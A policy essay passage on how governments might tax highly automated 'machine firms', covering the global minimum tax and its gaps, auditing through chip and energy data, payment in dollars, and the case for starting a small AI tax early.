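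More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a global minimum corporate tax to discourage relocation. It sets a rate of 15 per cent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays a lower rate in one country, other countries where it operates can collect the difference, so it gains little from using a tax haven. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likewise concludes that capital taxes would often need international cooperation.

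However, the minimum tax would miss machine firms that kept reinvesting. When a company postpones tax by deducting equipment early, the rules generally count the postponed tax as paid. The machine firms in the example could therefore meet the 15 per cent minimum on paper while paying almost nothing. The agreement is also fragile. In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries collect the difference.

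Machine firms may trade too fast for officials to follow, but a tax on profit or wealth doesn't require checking every payment. Officials could compare what a firm owned at the start and end of the year, and check its accounts against chip deliveries, energy use and the number of machines on its sites. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a three-stage audit that relies on monitoring AI hardware.

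Production inside a single company is harder to tax. If the machine firms merged and tax officials relied on the cost-based estimate that put their value added at 8 instead of 20, the tax would miss 60 per cent of the base. Inspectors could count the new robots, but they would still have to value each one.

Even if machine firms paid their taxes honestly, the revenue would help people only if it could be exchanged for things they want. Suppose the firms paid in their own currency and made nothing but mining robots and chips. The government would have plenty of money but little that people want to buy with it. It could demand payment in kind, such as electricity or houses, but then officials would have to decide what to ask for.

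A government could instead require machine firms to pay their taxes in dollars, which they would have to earn by selling something to people. Colonial governments in Africa did something similar when they imposed hut taxes payable in cash, partly to force farmers who grew their own food to work for wages. A machine economy that depended on a government's courts or land might have to comply, but one that needed nothing from people could refuse.

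### When to start

Taxing AI heavily now would raise little money. AI GDP, the closest available estimate of the tax base, was about $250 billion in 2025, so a 10 per cent tax on it would have raised $25 billion. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't pay federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models how a government could tax monopoly profits from AI to compensate the workers whom AI displaces. In the model, these profits are at first too small to cover the cost, so the government also has to tax workers whose wages rise, such as AI engineers. Later, the profits grow large enough to cover the whole cost.

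Some critics doubt that AI needs its own taxes. Holtz-Eakin argues that people will still have income and consumption for governments to tax. This is a good argument for now, but it depends on the gains from AI reaching people as income. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation expects a special AI tax to hurt innovation and competitiveness and would rather extend VAT to more digital services. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law for US states, would go further by banning taxes that single out AI or computing power. States that adopted it could still tax land or profits in general, but they could not impose a compute tax.

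The main argument for preparing early is that preparation takes a long time. If AI GDP doubled every year, then in a little over six years a 10 per cent tax on it would raise as much as US payroll taxes do now. Tax systems have usually taken longer than that to change. Weinzierl (2025), in a discussion of Korinek and Lockwood's work, notes that governments introduced modern income taxes and VAT in response to major economic changes, sometimes belatedly. Faivre and Cen see one advantage for tax laws in the United States, though, because Congress can pass them with a simple majority.

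Machine firms might also become harder to tax as they grow richer and less dependent on people. If governments had a 10 per cent chance each year of permanently losing the power to tax them, the chance of keeping that power for ten years would be only 35 per cent. If a 1 per cent tax from the start halved the yearly risk by keeping auditors trained and treaties in force, the chance would rise to 60 per cent. The tax would make the machine economy about 10 per cent smaller by year 10, but the expected revenue from any later tax would still be about 55 per cent higher.

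A government could do some of this without collecting a tax, by requiring large AI firms to report their chips, energy use and self-built equipment, and to identify their owners. But a small tax would also give firms a reason to dispute the definitions in court, so judges could settle what counts as a robot or an AI business while little money was at stake.
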